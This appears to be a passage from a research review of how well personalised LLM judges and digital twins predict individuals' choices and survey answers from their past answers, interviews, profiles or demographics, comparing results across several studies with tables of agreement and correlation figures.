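Training improved the P-GenRM judge further. The 8B version reached 72.68% agreement on Arena and 65.32% on PRISM, compared with 67.21% and 63.27% for a reward model of the same size without user information. Averaging 16 verdicts based on the user's own history and eight based on similar users' histories raised agreement to 75.92% and 68.06%. With only the eight similar users' histories, agreement was 66.90% and 57.65%, which is good evidence that the trained judge uses information specific to the individual.

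The strongest prompted judges in these tests, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are from 2025. Newer models may be better at finding a pattern in a few choices, but they may also predict shared tastes better without any user information, so adding that information would help less.

### Examples, value profiles and both

Chen and colleagues also tested value profiles in their 2026 study of four annotators. A model wrote a profile of each annotator from 50 examples that the annotator had labelled and explained, and the judge received the profile, the examples or both. The table shows agreement on the first task, which was deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

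| Information about the annotator | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 47.2% | 49.5% | 53.3% |
| Value profile | 33.8% | 49.2% | n/a | n/a |
| 50 examples | 38.0% | 53.5% | 59.8% | 63.5% |
| Both | 41.2% | 54.5% | 61.0% | 65.5% |

Examples helped much more than profiles. Adding a profile to the examples raised agreement by another one to three points for all four models, whereas in the SynthesizeMe experiment, adding the persona to the 70B judge's examples brought no gain. But each figure comes from 400 verdicts, so its margin of error is about five points, and all the models judged the same 100 items. In the second task, rating how closely two sentences were related, adding the profile changed the share of exact matches by −1.0 to +2.2 points.

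On that task, the profile alone was worse than no information for both small models, and it increased Llama 3.2 3B's average error by about one point. The profiles may have been too generic to help. For example, Llama 3.2 3B wrote in one profile for the first task that the annotator tends to choose "contradiction" when the two sentences have opposing meanings. That is what the label means, so it can't distinguish this annotator from the other three. Sorensen and colleagues found that value profiles preserve most of the usable information in a person's examples, but a much stronger model wrote those profiles, and the models that read them had been trained on the task.

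A profile may be more useful than the examples themselves when there are few examples. With three examples from each annotator, Qwen3 4B agreed with the annotators 55% of the time when it had a profile written from those examples and 46% when it had the examples themselves. With 50 examples, agreement was 49% using the profile and 54% using the examples. The scores rose and fell irregularly in between, so this could be chance, and Llama 3.2 3B showed a difference of only three points with three examples.

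## Why hundreds of survey answers can add little

Few of the judges described so far saw more than 50 of a person's choices. Research on digital twins tests whether much longer records help. A digital twin is a language model that receives a person's earlier survey answers and predicts how the same person will answer new questions.

Twins and personalised judges use similar information but predict different things. A twin of Tomasz Wrona might predict whether he supports a 20 mph speed limit, while a judge predicts which of two texts about the limit he would choose. A twin can't look for the better-written option, as a judge can, but it can still guess the answer most people give. A judge's examples are also usually verdicts of the same kind it has to predict, whereas a twin may have to predict an opinion about hiring software from a personality test.

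### Nineteen new studies with the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the broadest tests of digital twins. The test started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered 500 questions in around two and a half hours. More than half the questions came from personality tests. The rest covered demographics, reasoning ability, economic preferences, prices and biases in judgement.

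The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as news sharing, privacy and hiring algorithms. They registered the studies and 164 outcomes in advance, and 1,784 people took part. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as each participant, with all of that person's earlier answers in its prompt.

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The researchers computed the correlation across people for each outcome and averaged the results.

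| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic fields | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On accuracy, the difference between all the answers and the demographic fields alone was not statistically significant. Nearly nine-tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers came without any information about the person. The full history helped more with the correlation, but 0.197 is still low and corresponds to about 4% of the variance between people. (The correlation without information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.)

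Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several others, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero gave the best overall results, with an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232.

### Why the correlation rose and accuracy barely moved

For one outcome, how far people felt a lack of control, the full history raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins ranked people much better, but their answers were hardly any closer to the real ones. Exaggerated differences between people, as in the earlier example of two judges, can produce this pattern.

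Even perfectly calibrated twins could not have turned such a small rise in correlation into a large gain in accuracy. If a prediction makes the best linear use of its information, its typical error is √(1 − *r*²) times the error from predicting the average for everyone, where *r* is the correlation. A correlation of 0.145 reduces the error by 1.1%, and 0.197 reduces it by 2.0%. The twins' average error was about a quarter of the scale, so the extra reduction is roughly 0.002, the same as the observed difference in accuracy. The twins don't use their information this well, so the close match is partly luck.

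For a personalised judge, the correlation is the more relevant figure, and on that measure the 500 answers did help, though not by much.

### Interviews and surveys about similar subjects

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger benefit. In the study, 1,052 US adults talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They then took the General Social Survey, which covers attitudes and personal circumstances, and a personality test, and played five economic games with real payments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

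The latest version of the study uses a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, to predict each person's answers. When the prompt included survey answers, the researchers removed the answers to the questions being predicted and, for personality questions, all answers about the same trait.

| Information about the person | General Social Survey, exact answers | Personality, correlation | Economic games, average error |
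|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common or average answer) | 59.3% | n/a | 0.28 |
| Short self-written description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Demographic fields | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the General Social Survey, demographic fields and self-written descriptions did about as well as guessing the most common answer for everyone. Interviews and survey answers each scored about nine points higher than demographic fields, and the two together scored 12 points higher.

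Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency to get a normalised accuracy. For the figures above, this gives 0.87 for interviews and 0.76 for demographic fields. The gap was similar in an earlier version of the study, for which *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports 0.83 and 0.74.

Peng and colleagues objected to the earlier version because the interviews are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the interviews overlap with the test questions. If someone tells an interviewer that they go to church every Sunday, a model can predict their answer about church attendance just by repeating that statement.

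Park and colleagues have since compared all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar, leaving 150. People can still volunteer answers to the remaining questions without being asked. The researchers estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one in ten of these questions and grounds for inferring the answers to roughly another four in ten. Such answers are legitimate evidence if a developer has them, but the nine-point gain depends on this overlap between the interviews and the survey, so it may not carry over to subjects that the interviews left out.

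### Retrieval from years of panel surveys

In most long histories, only a few answers are relevant to a new question. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore tested retrieval in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* Their data came from the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch people year after year. They used answers from before 2023 to predict what 500 people said later.

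In one test, the history came from one-off surveys and the new questions came from the panel's regular questionnaires, so the prompt did not include a person's earlier answers to those questions. The table shows how often the predictions exactly matched people's answers.

| Information about the person | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | n/a |
| 34 background variables | 50.7% | 51.5% |
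| Background variables and a written profile | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| The same, with answers retrieved by shared words | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| The same, with answers retrieved by meaning | 53.1% | 53.4% |

The prompts with retrieval were among the best on nearly every measure, but their predictions were still wrong for almost half of the answers. Retrieval added about one point over the written profile alone. The choice between the two retrieval methods made almost no difference.

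The predictions resembled the population much more than individuals. With GPT-5.4, the distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers to a question fell from 0.530 without information to 0.306 with retrieval by meaning, where 0 is a perfect match. Exact matches were rarest on questions that divided people and for respondents with unusual patterns of answers, which are the cases where a judge most needs information about the user.

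### How far the history is from the new question

The gains may have been small because the earlier answers had too little to do with the new questions. In Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, by contrast, the history and test questions came from the same survey, the German Socio-Economic Panel. They set aside 183 questions at random and gave small open models the answers to up to 728 others, after removing near-duplicates. Because the split was random, a test question about someone's job or housing probably had closely related questions in the history.

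With Qwen3 30B, accuracy was about 0.65 without information about the person, 0.706 with demographic fields and 0.762 with the full history. The correlation rose from 0.265 with demographic fields to 0.504 with everything. When the model reasoned before answering, the correlation reached 0.590, three times the figure for the twins in the 19 studies.

| History | What the model predicted | Gain over demographic fields |
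|---|---|---|
| Personality, reasoning and economic tests | New studies on other subjects | 0.2 points |
| One-off Dutch surveys | Regular panel questionnaires | 2.4 points |
| Most of a German survey | Other questions in the same survey | 5.6 points |
| US survey answers | Other questions in the General Social Survey | 8.9 points |
| US survey answers | Choices in economic games | None |

The pattern fits the explanation, but the gains are only roughly comparable. The scores in the first and third rows give partial credit for near misses, while those in the second and fourth count only exact matches. The studies also used different people and models. Kinzinger and Hartmann think their survey contains more information about individuals than the personality and reasoning tests in Twin-2K-500.

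The last two rows are a better comparison because they share the same people, model and source of survey answers. The answers helped predict other survey answers but not choices in the games, even though those choices were quite stable (a correlation of 0.90 after two weeks). The difference between survey questions and games may not be the only reason, because the model also tended to predict choices that earn more money than people's real ones. Park and colleagues found another sign that similarity matters within the General Social Survey, where earlier survey answers predicted attitudes better than interviews did, but interviews were better for predicting work and family background.

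Peng and colleagues also checked whether the 500 answers contained enough information to predict the new outcomes. For each outcome, they trained a conventional statistical model on the histories and new answers of up to 650 participants, then tested it on other participants. The correlation between its predictions and their actual answers stayed below 0.29. The digital twins had seen nobody's answers to the new questions, but they did about as well as this model did when trained on 180 people. Most of what made people answer differently from one another was therefore probably missing from the histories or too hard to extract from them.

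A judge that has a user's past verdicts on chatbot answers has evidence more closely related to what it must predict than these twins had. If Tomasz has chosen between short and long answers before, those choices bear directly on the one he faces now. His answers to hundreds of personality questions would bear on it only indirectly, and a developer who collected them might gain almost nothing over a short questionnaire.

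How a prompt presents the history can also matter. In the German study, raw questions and answers gave higher accuracy than a narrative summary in every comparison that used the full history, by 0.3 to 9.8 points. One summary reduced "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, to a statement that the person does not get annoyed. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full history worked about as well, but their summary kept test scores and percentile ranks.

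### Do twins rely too much on group tendencies?

A twin might also ignore useful information in favour of demographic stereotypes. In the 19 studies, the answers of twins with a full history differed by an average of 0.132 of the scale from those of twins with only demographic fields, but by 0.252 from the real people's answers. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins relied heavily on demographics.

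These distances are weaker evidence than they seem. The same model made both sets of predictions, with the demographic fields in both prompts. People's real answers also vary for many reasons that neither prompt could reveal. Even a twin that used its history perfectly would probably be closer to another prediction than to the person.

Richer and more relevant information can also move a model away from its default, meaning the predictions it makes for an unspecified person. In a test on 200 people, Park and colleagues found that predictions from demographic fields matched the person 61% of the time and the default 75% of the time. Predictions from interviews and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the default 64% of the time.

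In *Answering the persona, not the person*, published in November, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found a different problem. They described 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey using 31 attributes each: country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 answers about their values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each respondent.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
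|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the attributes, as a share of the variance in people's answers | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Correlation with the real person's answers | n/a | 0.279 | 0.259 |

The attributes accounted for two to three times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. People with the same profile still disagree, but the models answer as if the profile nearly settled the question.

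Here the attributes contained information that the models failed to use well. A regression trained on other respondents' answers reached a correlation of 0.436 from the same 31 attributes, though it could learn how the attributes relate to these particular questions, which a prompted model has to infer.

The models' guesses relied too much on attributes that resembled the question. For example, people's views on reducing income differences depended more on their country than on anything else in the profile. How much they valued equal treatment accounted for only 14% of the predictable variation in people's answers, but 48% in Gemini's and 67% in GPT-5-mini's. Across all 15 questions, both models gave country less relative weight than it had in people's answers, so relying too much on group membership does not fully explain their errors.

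Tomasz remarked that he likes people who say what they mean. A personalised judge could make the same mistake with this remark and predict with near certainty that he would choose the blunter answer.

Removing the most influential attributes doesn't solve this problem. When the researchers withheld the top three for each question, the persona explained about half as much of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but the model gave more weight to the remaining attributes.

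### Do twins' answers vary too little?

Twins in the 19 studies gave less varied answers than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In an extreme case from the European data, GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" in politics for 89% of its personas, compared with 33% of the real respondents. A judge that behaved like this would give almost every user the same verdict.

Low variation in a model's predictions is often a result of weak information. The best predictions normally vary less than the answers they predict. If their correlation with people's answers is *r*, the spread that minimises the squared error is *r* times the spread of the real answers. With a correlation of 0.2, the predictions should vary only a fifth as much as the answers. Making them more varied would help them look like a real population's answers, but it would increase the errors about individuals unless the model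 also learned something new about each person.

By this standard, the answers of the models that Suchecki and Florès tested varied too much. Their variance was 87% of the human variance for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5-mini, while a regression on the same attributes could predict only about 19% of the human variance. In the German study, Ministral 3 14B's answers varied slightly more than people's, but it was the least accurate of the three models.

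Asking the model several times does not supply the missing differences between people either. The variance across GPT-5-mini's repeated answers was only 12% of the variance among people that the attributes left unexplained, and it was random, so it could not match what a particular person thinks.

Relevant information can make predictions both more varied and more accurate. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, reports that models gave more diverse answers when they had people's survey responses than when they had only demographic fields. With interviews and survey answers, the spread of Park and colleagues' predictions rose from 70% to 87% of the spread in participants' own answers, and the share of predictions that were exactly right rose by 12 percentage points.
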